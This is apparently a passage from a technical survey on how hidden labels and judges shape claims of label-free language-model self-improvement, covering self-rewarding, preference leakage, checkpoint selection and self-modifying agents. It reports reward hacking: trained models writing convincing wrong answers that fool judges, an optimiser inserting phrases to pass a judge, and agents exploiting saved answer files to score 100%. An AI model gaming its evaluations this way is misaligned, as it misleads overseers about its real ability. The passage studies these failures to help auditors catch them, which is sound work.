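Later work shows that preference training can succeed without a strong critic. The Tulu 3 recipe used answers from large models, scored by GPT-4o, to raise an 8-billion-parameter model's average on 11 benchmarks from 57.2 to 63.0. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) replaced the large models and GPT-4o with two small Qwen2.5 models, and always marked the 3-billion-parameter model's answer as better than the 1.5-billion-parameter model's, without checking either. Trained on these pairs, the same 8B model reached 63.4. When GPT-4o relabelled the pairs, the model scored 62.9, so GPT-4o's judgement did not improve the average.

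The rule "the larger model is better" is still a supervision signal. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained a Llama 8B model to prefer its own answers over a smaller Llama's, and its average on eight benchmarks rose from 63.9 to 64.3. When they reversed the preference, the average fell to 63.2.

The small teacher, Qwen2.5 3B, was also weak only on average. Before this training it scored 63.1% on MATH, about twice the student's 31.2%, so it may have passed on some mathematical skill. A version with two small Llama models is better evidence, because the larger of them scored 75.7% on GSM8K, slightly below the student's 76.0%, and the student still rose to 81.5%.

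In these experiments, training the 8B model to prefer the 3B model's answers helped more than fine-tuning it on answers from a 72B model, which seems to contradict Sharma and colleagues. The difference is probably due to the starting models. Sharma and colleagues began with base models, while the 8B model had already been fine-tuned on human-written and GPT-4o answers, so it had less to gain from further fine-tuning of this kind.

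### What Self-Rewarding Language Models received

Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, used the model in training as its own judge. In each round, the model writes four answers to a prompt and scores each one out of five. DPO then trains it to prefer its highest-scoring answer to its lowest-scoring one. The starting model was Llama 2 70B, and the rest of the inventory looks like this:

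| Point | What enters | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Seed answers | 3,200 highly ranked examples | People |
| Judge training | 1,630 graded examples | The model's own gradings, kept only where they agree with human rankings |
| Scoring rubric | Five criteria | Researchers |
| New prompts | Several thousand requests | Llama 2-Chat 70B |
| Answers and scores | 3,964 pairs, then 6,942 pairs | The model in training |
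| Checkpoint choice | Comparisons on 253 prompts | Claude 2 |
| Scoring | Win rates | Mostly GPT-4 |

The model generates its own preference pairs, as the name suggests, but it learned to judge from human rankings, and an outside model chose the checkpoints. The paper discloses all of this. The source of the new prompts matters less, because a prompt doesn't indicate which answer is better, and an appendix shows that the model being trained could also write them.

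The human rankings also account for most of the improvement in judging. On held-out pairs, the model agreed with human rankings 65.1% of the time after fine-tuning on the seed answers alone and 78.7% after the judge training. Two rounds of self-rewarding raised this to 81.7%, so the loop added 3.0 points of the 16.6-point gain.

Answer quality seemed to rise during the loop. The win rate against GPT-4 Turbo went from 9.9% to 20.4%, and the researchers' blind comparisons on 50 instructions showed the same trend. But the answers also became 2.3 times as long, and model judges tend to favour longer answers. GSM8K accuracy fell from 60.3% to 57.7% over the same two rounds. Yuan and colleagues conclude that the method mainly helps a model use knowledge it already has.

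Some successors rely on outside judges more directly. *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) uses GPT-4o to prepare its judge-training examples, and *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) uses Llama 3 70B to score such examples. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026), a theoretical paper, instead defines the reward in its training procedure as the model's own log-probability for an answer. That reward uses no outside judge, but it is closer to the confidence rewards of the previous section than to a model grading with a rubric, so guarantees about it don't automatically apply to rubric grading.

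### Preference leakage

If GPT-4o writes a student model's training answers and also judges the student, it may reward its own style. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) gives this problem its name and identifies three relationships between the data generator and the judge that can cause it. The two can be the same model, one can descend from the other, or they can belong to the same model family.

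The researchers had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer 30,000 prompts, and trained a separate student on each model's answers. Each model then judged the students against one another. To calculate the leakage score, take the win rate a judge gives its own student, subtract the average of the win rates that this judge and a second judge give that student, and divide the difference by that average. For example, if two judges each give their own student a 60% win rate and the other's student 40%, the score is 20%.

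With Mistral 7B as the student, the score was 23.6% for the pair GPT-4o and Gemini, 16.4% for Llama and Gemini, and about zero for GPT-4o and Llama. The problem therefore appeared in two of the three pairs, both of which include Gemini. For GPT-4o and Gemini, the researchers also varied how closely the judges were related to the data generators. The score was 19–22% when one model descended from the other, 8.9% for close relatives in one family, and 2.8% for more distant ones.

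The judges could not reliably recognise their own students' answers, so asking a judge whether it is biased won't reveal the bias. A small classifier trained to do so identified the right student 82% of the time, which suggests that students pick up recognisable habits of style and format. Rewriting answers to remove their style cut the leakage between GPT and Gemini from 17.5% to 9.0%. Leakage was smallest on questions with definite answers, such as mathematics.

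Leakage also depends on the training method. Fine-tuning on a model's answers produced the 23.6% score, while DPO on its preferences produced 5.2%. This weakens the comparison by Sharma and colleagues, because GPT-4 judged both students that had copied its answers and students that had only learned from its preferences, so leakage could have favoured the first group. Their version with Claude has the same flaw, since Claude also judged its own students. Repeating the comparison with human judges, or with a judge from an unrelated model family, would show whether copying works as well as feedback.

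### More approval without more accuracy

When a model judges its own answers, an auditor can check its verdicts against an answer key the model never sees. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, did this with Qwen3-4B on GSM8K. In each round, the model wrote four answers to each of 128 training questions and judged them without a reference answer. DPO then trained it to prefer answers it had accepted over those it had rejected. A separate program compared the final answers with the answer key, but only to measure accuracy.

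After two rounds, the judge's approval rate on the 1,319 test questions had risen from 0.72 to 0.94. Accuracy had stayed at about 0.20.

A little algebra shows where such a gap can come from. Let A be the model's accuracy, FP the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts (its false positives) and FN the share of right answers that it rejects. The judge approves the right answers it doesn't reject and the wrong answers it mistakenly accepts, so

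approval rate = A × (1 − FN) + (1 − A) × FP.

Subtracting the accuracy gives

gap = (1 − A) × FP − A × FN.

FP cannot exceed 1 and FN cannot fall below 0, so the gap is at most 1 − A. A model that is right 90% of the time can have a gap of at most 10 points, while one that is right 20% of the time can have a gap of up to 80. When A is the current accuracy, the bound follows from the definitions and cannot fail, although Zhou calls it falsifiable. A version that uses the accuracy before training could fail if training made the model less accurate. The experiment does show how close training came to the limit, with a gap of 73.5 points out of a possible 79.1.

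Two controls help identify the cause. In the first, the untrained model served as a fixed judge, and the share of wrong answers it accepted still rose from 65% to 89% on a sample of 128 questions, so the answers had become more persuasive and the judge had not simply become more lenient. In the second, the researcher rewarded answers that matched the answer key and changed nothing else in the training. The gap barely moved and accuracy rose by about 3 points, so the judge's reward, not DPO, caused the inflation.

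### Other judges accepted the same errors

The obvious defence is to use a stronger judge or several judges. Zhou had other models judge the same answers without retraining anything. The table shows the share of wrong answers that each model accepted in one of the three training runs.

| Judge | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the model itself) | 65% | 91% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% |
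| Llama 3.1 8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 76% | 92% |
| Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma, all agreeing | 44% | 55% |

Every judge accepted more wrong answers after training, including those not used in it. In this run, the mildest of three, requiring all three families to agree still let through 55% of wrong answers. The average across the three runs was 65%. If the judges had erred independently, all three would have accepted about 47% of wrong answers in this run. They apparently respond to some of the same features, so adding judges helps less than it seems to.

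Using the three judges' agreement as the training reward raised the share of wrong answers that all three accepted from 41% to 73% and did not improve accuracy. The share accepted by Qwen3-14B, which had no part in that reward, also rose, from 56% to 85%.

### Answering before judging

The remedy that worked for Zhou was to make the judge write down its own answer before comparing it with the one it was shown, and accept only a match. The judge then accepted 1.2% of wrong answers, down from 71.9% when it was told to solve the problem itself and reject the answer if uncertain.

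This happens because seeing an answer pulls the judge towards it. A judge that solves a problem independently accepts a wrong answer only if it makes the same mistake, so its false positive rate cannot exceed its own error rate. Qwen3-4B could solve 93% of the problems, so its limit is about 7%. The judge that was told to recompute accepted 71.9% of wrong answers, far above that limit, so it was not working independently.

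The 1.2% comes from a sample with about 90 wrong answers, so it represents roughly one mistake. A larger test supports it. The judge solved all 1,319 questions without seeing the candidate answers, and it accepted about 1% of the wrong answers and 97% of the right ones.

Independence may not be the only cause. The remedy also replaces a score with an exact match, and it may let the judge reason more before deciding. The scoring judge was limited to 256 tokens, and its format put the score before the explanation. In a later experiment with Gemma, the model that solved the problems first could reason for 2,048 tokens. A cleaner test would give both judges the same number of tokens and let both reason before deciding.

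The judge's independent answer is a pseudo-label when used as a training reward. Using it this way prevented the inflation, with no wrong answers accepted out of about 380. Accuracy still stayed flat, so preventing a model from exploiting its reward does not necessarily improve the model.

### How far the result extends

Zhou, the study's only author, tested models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters and deliberately kept accuracy low by turning off the model's thinking mode and asking for a short structured reply. When the 4B model could reason normally, it got 84% of a related set of problems right and the gap was only 8.6 points. On TruthfulQA, a test of factual questions, the model was right 89% of the time and there was no inflation.

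Results also varied between models. When Gemma 3 12B was both the model being trained and the judge, approval rose in three of five runs and stayed roughly flat in the other two. The effect was weaker with Llama 3.1 8B because that judge was strict from the start.

The bound suggests that capable models could have the same problem on questions they mostly get wrong, but these experiments don't show that training would exploit it. The best evidence outside the artificial setting comes from programming. Qwen3-1.7B, reasoning normally, wrote 16 programs for each problem, and the same model then chose among them. With more programs to choose from, the gap grew from 20 to 59 points, while the share of chosen programs that passed hidden tests rose only from 27% to 29%. Making the judge answer first helped an 8B judge but slightly hurt the 1.7B one, which could not solve most of the problems itself.

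The remedy also needs a final answer to compare. For open-ended work, the information in the judge's prompt may matter more than the judge's strength. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) compared three judges, the most expensive of which cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest. On one error-detection test, where chance is 0.5, the best judge without the source text scored 0.587 and the worst judge with it scored 0.775.

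They also had a model revise its answers using a judge's feedback. When the judge could not see the instructions, the share of requirements met fell from 84% to 70%. Simply telling the model to revise raised the share to 87%, and giving it a correct list of the failures raised it to 90%. An inventory should therefore record everything the judge sees. A source document or list of requirements in the judge's prompt may explain a gain that a paper credits to the judge's ability.

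### Failures in production

Developers also use model judges to improve prompts. An optimiser rewrites a system's instructions, a judge scores the results, and the program keeps the best-scoring version. The score is a supervision signal even though no weights change. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes eleven failures from months of running such loops on contract review, compliance and code quality.

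In one of them, the optimiser learned which phrases made the judge more likely to pass an explanation, and added them to every one. The pass rate for reasoning rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system was no better at finding defects. This resembles the inflation in Zhou's experiment, although here only the prompt changed.

Several of the other failures had little to do with the judge's opinions:

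- An optimiser replaced a grading rubric with a placeholder. The grader's output became unreadable, so the program recorded a default score of 3 for everything. This happened to be closer to the reference scores than the original grades, and the program selected the broken prompt.
- A data-processing error labelled a faulty contract as compliant. The optimiser deleted correct tax rules from the prompt in order to agree with the label.
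- Agents found saved answer files and scored 100% on 47 contract cases. Without access to the files, they scored 68.1%.

The last failure was discovered because one of the 47 cases had a nonsensical reference answer that no honest agent would give. Wahi now plants such cases so that a perfect score triggers an investigation. Mechanical checks can also overrule the judge. A change stays only if the measured pass rate doesn't fall, and this rule reversed six changes that a model reviewer had approved, including one that had cut a pass rate from 88.9% to 33.3%. But a fixed check can give wrong results if its labels are wrong, as the mislabelled contract shows.

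Asking the judge for its reasoning before its score raised its exact agreement with reference scores on 54 code repositories from 42.6% to 51.9%, while rewriting its rubric did not improve agreement. The gain was five repositories in a single run, and a model supplied the reference scores for 39 of the 54. The study also has a single author, uses one model family and relies on private systems, so it is better evidence that these failures occur than of how often they occur.

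### Three checks for a model judge

To find out how much an outside judge contributes, an auditor can replace it with a frozen copy of the starting model and repeat the training, keeping everything else the same, including the instructions and the number of comparisons. Any gain that remains did not require the outside judge's knowledge. If the gain disappears, the auditor should try a few other judging prompts before drawing a conclusion, because a model can judge badly just because of how the prompt is worded. Yuan and colleagues found that changing the prompt raised one model's agreement with human rankings from 26.6% to 65.1%.

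A method that uses a stronger model also needs a plain distillation baseline, in which the stronger model answers the same training prompts and the student is fine-tuned on those answers. If the baseline performs as well as the method, the method may be cheaper or more convenient, but its results aren't evidence that a model can improve without a better one to learn from. The final comparison needs human judges, tasks with definite answers, or a judge model unrelated to every model that supplied training data.

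For the remaining check, as in Zhou's experiment, the auditor sets aside questions with known answers, hides those answers from the judge, and measures the judge's approval rate and the model's accuracy before and after training. A frozen copy of the judge should score both sets of outputs, so that a change in the judge isn't mistaken for a change in the answers. The questions must be hard enough for the model to get many of them wrong, because if it is 95% accurate, approval can exceed accuracy by at most 5 points. For open-ended tasks, the auditor can plant faults in some of the answers, such as a missing requirement or a claim that contradicts the source, and count how many of the faulty answers the judge accepts.

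## Checking whether labels entered through tuning and selection

Even when training uses no labels, the reported score can depend on them. Label-free training often improves a model for a while and then ruins it, so researchers have to decide which checkpoint to keep. They also choose the prompt, the number of rounds and the strictness of any filter. If they make these choices by comparing accuracy on labelled problems, the labels help determine which model they report.

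Using labels to choose between versions of a model makes a claim of label-free improvement inaccurate. If the labels come from a separate set of problems, which is ordinary practice, the test score is still a fair measure of the model. Choosing with the test problems also inflates the score, because the version that scores best does so partly by luck.

### Lessons from earlier research

Semi-supervised learning trains a model on a few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones. In *Realistic Evaluation of Deep Semi-Supervised Learning Algorithms* (2018), Oliver and colleagues objected that researchers tuned such methods on unrealistically large labelled validation sets. When they compared models trained with 1,000 labelled photographs of house numbers, they could tell some of the methods apart with 1,000 validation images but not with 100, a more realistic number for someone short of labels.

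*Systematic comparison of semi-supervised and self-supervised learning for medical image classification* (2023) is more optimistic, reporting that tuning works with a validation set of realistic size and is often necessary on new data. It also cites a study that tuned on a validation set more than 50 times larger than its labelled training set. Tuning is therefore acceptable, but the validation labels belong in the count of labels used.

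The same problem reappeared in few-shot learning with language models, where a model learns a task from a handful of examples in its prompt or training data. Perez and colleagues (2021), in *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models*, noticed that researchers often used many additional labelled examples to choose the prompt and the training settings. When they chose prompts using only the handful of examples, the results were barely better than with randomly chosen ones. For ADAPET, a leading method at the time, choosing the settings this way lowered performance by 2–10% across eight tasks.

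### A threshold that decides whether a model improved

In the strict closed loop that Qi and colleagues tested, a model judges each of its own solutions 16 times. With a threshold of 0.6, a solution counts as good if at least 60% of the judgments are "correct", and as bad if at least 60% are "incorrect". The method discards the rest and trains the model to prefer good solutions to bad ones, without using ground truth in any of these steps.

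They tried four thresholds on three sizes of Google's Gemma 3. The table shows accuracy on logic puzzles after one round of training.

| Threshold | 1B model | 4B model | 12B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 7.8% | 31.0% | 47.5% |
| 0.5 | 5.7% | 38.4% | 48.0% |
| 0.6 | 5.6% | 40.7% | 51.1% |
| 0.7 | 6.5% | 39.6% | 50.1% |
| 0.8 | 8.4% | 39.7% | 47.5% |

Three of the four thresholds made the smallest model worse. In their discussion of model size, Qi and colleagues mention only the fourth, which they say gave a negligible improvement, from 7.8% to 8.4%. That 0.6-point gain is about as large as the standard deviation they report for that score. Picking a threshold at random would have lowered accuracy by just over a point on average.

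An appendix gives 0.6 as the default threshold, at which the result would have fallen to 5.6%. The paper describes no validation set, and Qi and colleagues list "Report best threshold" under methodology in their conference slides. They therefore appear to have chosen the thresholds by accuracy on the test puzzles.

The choice of threshold can't explain the 4B model's improvement, because every threshold raised its accuracy by at least 7.4 points. For the 12B model, the best threshold raised accuracy by 3.6 points, and the average gain across thresholds was 1.7. The choice also affects the finding that repeated training kept helping the 4B model. Its reported scores after one, two and three rounds are 40.7%, 43.3% and 44.1%, but the third round used a threshold of 0.5. With a threshold of 0.6 in every round, the third round would have lowered accuracy to 42.5%. Qi and colleagues publish the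 results for every threshold, so readers can check this.

Labels also helped to choose a prompt. For training on a broader set of reasoning questions, Qi and colleagues compared several judging prompts by how often the resulting verdicts agreed with those of Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger model that had access to the correct answers. An inventory should list both the answers and Gemini's verdicts under the choice of prompt, even though the training loop received neither.

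Picking one of four thresholds carries at most 2 bits of information, but for the smallest model that choice determined whether the reported result was a loss or a small gain.

### The luckiest of ten checkpoints

Suppose training changes nothing, and a researcher saves ten checkpoints that each have a 20% chance of solving any problem. The researcher tests each one on 60 problems, with one answer per problem. If all the results are independent, the standard deviation of each score is

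√(0.2 × 0.8 ÷ 60) = 5.2 points.

The highest of ten independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the best checkpoint should score about 8 points too high, or 28% when its true accuracy is 20%. An exact calculation with whole numbers of problems gives 8.2 points. If the researcher also tries four thresholds, there are 40 candidates, and the best should score about 11 points too high.

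Real checkpoints usually give a smaller advantage. Checkpoints from one training run tend to solve the same problems, and a correlation of 0.75 between their scores would halve the advantage from 8 points to about 4. Accuracy also varies less when some problems are easy for the model and others impossible. Sampling more answers per problem reduces the advantage too, and 16 per problem would cut it from 8 points to about 2.

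In *Phantom Gains*, Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) used a similar test of 60 competition problems. They sampled 128 answers per problem, and their measurements of the untrained Qwen3-8B's accuracy stayed between 17.5% and 18.0%. Taking only the model's most likely answer cannot replace this sampling. When they tried that twice on each of 200 other problems, the grade switched between correct and incorrect on 16 of them, mainly because the server processed many requests together.

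Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026), in *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, measured the effect of selection on real checkpoints. For each of 75 training runs, they split the test problems in half, picked the checkpoint with the highest accuracy on one half, and compared it with the run's final checkpoint on both halves. The selected checkpoint was 1.33 points better on the half used to pick it and 0.05 points better on the other, so nearly all of the apparent gain was luck. The 1.33-point advantage is far below 8 points, as one would expect with larger tests and similar checkpoints, but many self-improvement papers report gains of only a few points.

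### Agents that rewrite their own code

Some systems improve through selection instead of training. The best-known is the Darwin Gödel Machine (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), named after the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change is beneficial. The practical version replaces the proof with a benchmark score.

The system starts with a simple coding agent, a program that lets a fixed language model run commands and edit files. In each of 80 steps, it picks a parent from an archive of agents, favouring those with high scores and few offspring. The parent reads the logs of its own benchmark attempts, proposes a new feature and adds it to a copy of its own code. The system then tests the new agent and keeps it in the archive if it can still edit code, however badly it scores. But the scores influence which agents have offspring and which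 one the paper reports as the best.

These scores come from the benchmarks' own tests. An agent never sees the tests while solving a task, so each attempt is fair. Across generations, however, the test results guide the search, much as a reward guides training.

To save money, Zhang and colleagues tested every agent on 10 tasks and only the promising ones on more. They expanded the tests to 60 and then 200 tasks on SWE-bench, and to 50 on Polyglot, a benchmark of programming exercises in several languages. The headline SWE-bench result comes from the same tasks that guided the selection, while the headline Polyglot result comes from the full benchmark.

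| Agent improved on | Tested on | First agent | Best agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | SWE-bench tasks used for selection | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| Polyglot | 50 Polyglot tasks used for selection | 14.0% | 38.0% |
| Polyglot | Full Polyglot benchmark | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| SWE-bench | Full Polyglot benchmark | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| Polyglot | SWE-bench | 20.0% | 24.5% |

Luck cannot explain the 30-point rise on SWE-bench, because the standard deviation of a score on 200 tasks is about 3.5 points at 50% accuracy. The agents could still have adapted to those particular tasks. On Polyglot, the gain shrank from 24.0 points on the 50 tasks used for selection to 16.5 on the full benchmark, which includes those 50.

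The last two rows are the fairest test because each agent was tested on a benchmark whose tasks the search had not used. The agent developed on SWE-bench gained 14.7 points on Polyglot, almost as much as the agent developed on Polyglot itself. This is good evidence that it had become better at programming in general. The agent developed on Polyglot gained only 4.5 points on SWE-bench.

Zhang and colleagues also tested the best agents with different language models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the SWE-bench agent's score rose from 19.0% to 59.5%, although on the same tasks as before. On Polyglot, where the search had used OpenAI's o3-mini, the gains were only 1.3 and 1.2 points with two Claude models. They present these results as evidence that the improvements generalise across models, but most of the Polyglot agent's improvement seems to have been specific to o3-mini.

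Other experiments tested the search and the self-modification separately. When the first agent wrote all of the changes, instead of each agent modifying itself, the SWE-bench score still reached 39.0%. When the system always modified its latest working version instead of choosing from the archive, the score reached only 23.0%. The archive was therefore essential, and an accurate claim would be "the agent rewrote its own code, and benchmark tests guided which versions it built on".

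*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* describes a later system, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by how productive an agent's descendants are as a group. An auditor would still need to find out which tests are used to compute that measure. Another later system, Live-SWE-Agent, instead changes its tools while working on a task, which leaves less room for choosing among finished versions by score.

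### Prompt optimisers

Prompt optimisers, like the one in Wahi's contract-review system, run a similar search over instructions. GEPA, a recent example, keeps a varied group of strong prompts instead of only the best one. The success marks may come from an answer key, a test suite or a model judge.

An optimised prompt can also store the answers themselves. *More Rules, Longer Lists?* (Qiu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark that would expose this. One task is to count flight segments, excluding those in "review queue B8". Lufthansa is already known to be in the queue, and feedback on the agent's practice attempts shows that Thai Airways is too, while ITA Airways is not. The hidden rule is that the queue contains the founding members of Star Alliance. An agent can pass the practice task by listing Lufthansa and Thai Airways, but the test includes other founding members, such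 as United Airlines.

The researchers tested GEPA and five other methods, some of which write notes or skills instead of a single prompt. With GPT-6-Luna, the best methods gained at most 5 points over an agent that never learned. Their notes usually contained the airline or other item that the feedback had revealed, but almost never the name of the group. This failure would not have shown up in practice scores. With the stronger GPT-6-Sol, two methods that keep written notes reached 78% accuracy, compared with about 53% with GPT-6-Luna. A method can therefore learn a rule from a few success marks, but showing this requires test tasks that the stored corrections do not answer.

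*Beyond Endpoint Performance* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also keeps test episodes out of the agent's updates in *EvoPathBench*, a benchmark based on market trading. Seven of nine learning methods beat a non-learning agent on new episodes similar to those they had practised. Four of those seven did worse than the non-learning agent when the researchers changed the opponents or how the market data was presented.

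### Memories of successful attempts

An agent can also improve by storing past attempts and looking up similar ones when it gets a new task. A common rule is to keep only successful attempts, and something other than the agent may decide which attempts succeeded.

*Evo-Memory* (Wei, Sachdeva and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark in which an agent works through a stream of tasks, and after each one its memory receives a signal of whether the answer was correct. Some tasks are set in simulated environments such as a household, where the simulator can check whether the agent has, say, put the cup in the right place. Others are competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions, where the signal has to come from an answer key. A household robot might get such feedback in use, but someone asking a new science question could not tell the agent whether its answer was correct.

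The agent is scored on the same tasks that fill its memory. It answers each task before learning whether it was right, so a task's mark can't raise the score on that task. But the agent receives an accurate mark after every task, so the result doesn't show how it would improve without those marks.

Wei and colleagues also tested keeping failures as well as successes in the agent's memory. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, an agent that only looked up similar past tasks completed an average of 56% of tasks in two simulated environments when failures were filtered out, and 38% when they were kept. Filtering requires correct marks, so much of this agent's performance depended on them. The researchers' own method, ReMem, lets the agent prune and reorganise its memory. When failures were kept, ReMem's average fell from 62% to 54% with Gemini and rose from 77% to 81% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. ReMem still used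 labels, because the stored attempts included the marks.

Cheng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *TAME*, disclose their success marks unusually clearly. After each task, their system tells the memory whether the final answer was right, always accurately, but does not reveal the correct answer. TAME keeps lessons from failures as well as successes, so an auditor who looked only for a filter would find none. The marks instead enter through a usefulness score for each memory, which starts at 0.5 and changes after every use by

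α × contribution × (result − current score),

where the result is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, α sets the speed of learning, and a language model estimates how much the memory contributed. Memories that contribute to right answers rise in the ranking, and the agent retrieves them more often.

An auditor should also check whether tasks repeat. If the memory holds an answer correctly marked as a success, it works as an answer key when the same question comes back. Near-duplicates cause a milder form of this problem. A stricter test would stop updating the memory after the practice tasks, then measure accuracy on new tasks with no further marks. Replacing the marks with the agent's own judgements of its answers would show how much it could learn without the marks.

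### Choosing without labels

The simplest label-free rule is to fix the length of training in advance and keep the final checkpoint. Another is to have every checkpoint answer the same unlabelled questions and keep the one that most often gives the most common answer.

Chang and colleagues compared these rules with labelled selection in 60 runs of supervised fine-tuning on mathematics. The table compares each choice with the final checkpoint on new test problems. The second column comes from 12 more runs on everyday-reasoning questions.

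| How they chose the checkpoint | Mathematics | Everyday reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on labelled validation problems | +0.01 points | +0.09 points |
| Agreement between checkpoints, no labels | +0.15 points | +0.12 points |
| Probability given to the reference answers | −0.70 points | −0.96 points |

The first two rows are too close to zero to tell apart from no effect. Avoiding labels therefore didn't measurably reduce accuracy, and one common way of using them did reduce it. Perez and colleagues found much larger losses from avoiding labels, probably because results vary more across prompts and training settings than across neighbouring checkpoints.

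These runs used good answers written in advance, so training was fairly stable. In label-free reinforcement learning, the final checkpoint may have collapsed. Voting between checkpoints could then fail too, because collapsed checkpoints that give the same answer to every question agree with one another.

*PragReST* (2026), a method for teaching models to understand implied meaning, selects its checkpoint by a different rule. The model generates a fresh set of questions, and the researchers keep the checkpoint whose answers score highest with the judge used in training. They don't use the test benchmarks to choose, so selection can't inflate the final scores. But the rule inherits any weakness in the judge. If training has taught the model to write convincing wrong answers, as in Zhou's experiment, the rule may select the checkpoint that does this best.

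The method in *Uncertainty-Guided Checkpoint Selection for Reinforcement Finetuning of Large Language Models* (2025) ranks checkpoints without a validation set. It uses the rewards in the training log, focusing on the questions where the model was most uncertain. The paper reports that this matches or beats selection on validation data. But if those rewards come from an answer key, the selection still depends on labels.

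Lin and colleagues found that agents often wrote updates that would have helped considerably on the held-out episodes, but adopted worse ones. A researcher who picked the update with the best held-out score would report a better agent, but would be crediting the agent with a choice the researcher made.

Researchers who have already tried several settings can report the average result across all of them alongside the best. In the experiment by Qi and colleagues, the smallest model averaged 6.6% across settings, down from 7.8% before training.

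## Experiments that show which source produced the gain

To find out which source in an inventory raised the score, researchers have to train the same starting model several times and change only the source used to judge which answers are right. The problems, the number of training examples and the test stay the same. They train one copy with judgments from ground truth and another with judgments from the source credited in the paper, and they also test a copy without this training.

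A difference in the number of training examples is easy to overlook. When Xu and colleagues used majority voting as originally published, they trained the model on the 60 test questions themselves and kept about 50 solutions per round. When they trained it to copy a stronger model, they used different problems and kept about 247. The different problems or the fivefold difference in data could have explained any gap in the final scores, so they ran a second comparison that matched both the problems and the amount of data.

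Researchers can also credit a gain to repeating a loop when the data produced it. In *The Frontier Must Grow* (2026), a 4-billion-parameter model writes its own problems and an interpreter supplies the answers. Training on these problems and answers roughly doubled the model's accuracy on a fresh exam. But a control with matched data did not show that repetition helped, so the interpreter's answers may explain the gain without it.

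*SQL-Zero* (2026) applies the design to turning questions into database queries. One model learned by self-play on 64 databases, and a control with the same training settings learned from 8,390 human-written question-and-query pairs for those databases. In the last of three iterations, the self-play model correctly answered 155 questions that the control missed, and the control correctly answered 129 that the self-play model missed. The difference between the models was not statistically significant in any iteration, so the paper's statement that zero labels beat human labels is too strong. Still, the human labels had no measurable advantage in this setup. They may be more useful than this control suggests, because another system trained differently on the same labels did better than self-play on the main benchmark.

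### Share of oracle gain

The *share of oracle gain* compares two improvements from the same starting model:

share = (accuracy without ground truth − starting accuracy) ÷ (accuracy with ground truth − starting accuracy).

A share of 100% means the method did as well without ground truth as with it. A negative share means training without ground truth made the model worse.

Qi and colleagues provide the numbers for this calculation on knights-and-knaves puzzles, in which each person either always lies or always tells the truth and the solver must work out who is which. They trained models on puzzles with two or three people and tested them on puzzles with two to eight. In the closed loop described earlier, the model learned from its own verdicts on eight solutions per training puzzle. The oracle version replaced those verdicts with a program that compared the solutions with the known answers.

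| Starting model | Untrained | Own verdicts | Ground truth | Share of oracle gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 7.8% | 5.6% | 12.5% | −47% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 31.0% | 40.7% | 46.6% | 62% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 47.5% | 51.1% | 53.6% | 59% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 17.3% | 19.4% | 30.6% | 16% |

The 4B model gained 9.7 points from its own verdicts and 15.6 from ground truth, so its own verdicts produced 62% as large a gain. The Gemma rows use the default confidence threshold, which keeps test answers out of the comparison. The two versions are not perfectly matched, because they may have trained on different numbers of pairs. The model's verdicts leave out solutions on which its repeated judgements were split, while an answer key can label every solution.

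### Choosing the right denominator

Qi and colleagues came closest to ground truth with the 12B model, which they say reached 98.5% of oracle performance. It scored 52.8%, and the oracle version scored 53.6%. But the untrained model already scored 47.5%, which is 89% of the oracle score. The method improved on the untrained model by 5.3 points and the oracle version by 6.1, so the method achieved 87% of the oracle version's gain.

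Even the 87% comes from comparing two different procedures. To reach 52.8%, the model wrote feedback on its solutions and revised them for up to four rounds, while the oracle version only checked first attempts. The paper reports no version that revises solutions using ground truth. When both versions only check first attempts, the share is 59%, as shown in the table.

A small denominator also makes the ratio unstable. The standard deviations of the 52.8% and 53.6% scores are 1.0 and 0.5 points. Shifting each score by one standard deviation, in opposite directions, would put the share anywhere from 65% to over 110%.

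Both versions also have to be trained for the same number of rounds. After three rounds with its own verdicts, the 4B model scored 44.1%, and its gain was 84% of the gain from a single round with ground truth. A fairer comparison trains both versions in two stages, first on puzzles with two or three people and then on puzzles with four or five. Qi and colleagues tried every combination of sources.

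| Verdicts in the first stage | Verdicts in the second stage | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Model's own | Model's own | 44.8% |
| Ground truth | Model's own | 47.5% |
| Model's own | Ground truth | 53.3% |
| Ground truth | Ground truth | 53.3% |

The top and bottom rows give a share of 62%, the same as after one round. The middle rows show that the answer key mattered more in the second stage, where it added 5.8 to 8.5 points, than in the first, where it added 2.7 points or nothing. The second stage's harder puzzles probably don't explain the difference, because a second round with ground truth on the same easy puzzles reached 53.2%. A developer with a limited budget for labels might therefore do best to use them after the model has trained on its own verdicts.

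### What the verdicts contained

How well each model could judge solutions helps explain why their results differed. Qi and colleagues gave two of the models 50 right and 50 wrong solutions to judge. The 1B model accepted 16 of the right ones and 15 of the wrong ones, so it could barely tell them apart. The 4B model accepted 26 right and 21 wrong, a small difference but enough to learn from. After one round of training, it accepted 31 right and 9 wrong, so its judging had improved along with its answers.

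Training raised the 4B model's accuracy on a single try but barely changed which puzzles it could solve with many tries, which is the pattern that sharpening predicts. Over three rounds, pass@1 rose by 13.1 points, while pass@32 was 78.0% before training and 77.4%, 78.2% and 78.8% after each round. MATH-500 showed the same pattern, with pass@1 rising by 2.5 points and pass@32 by 0.2.

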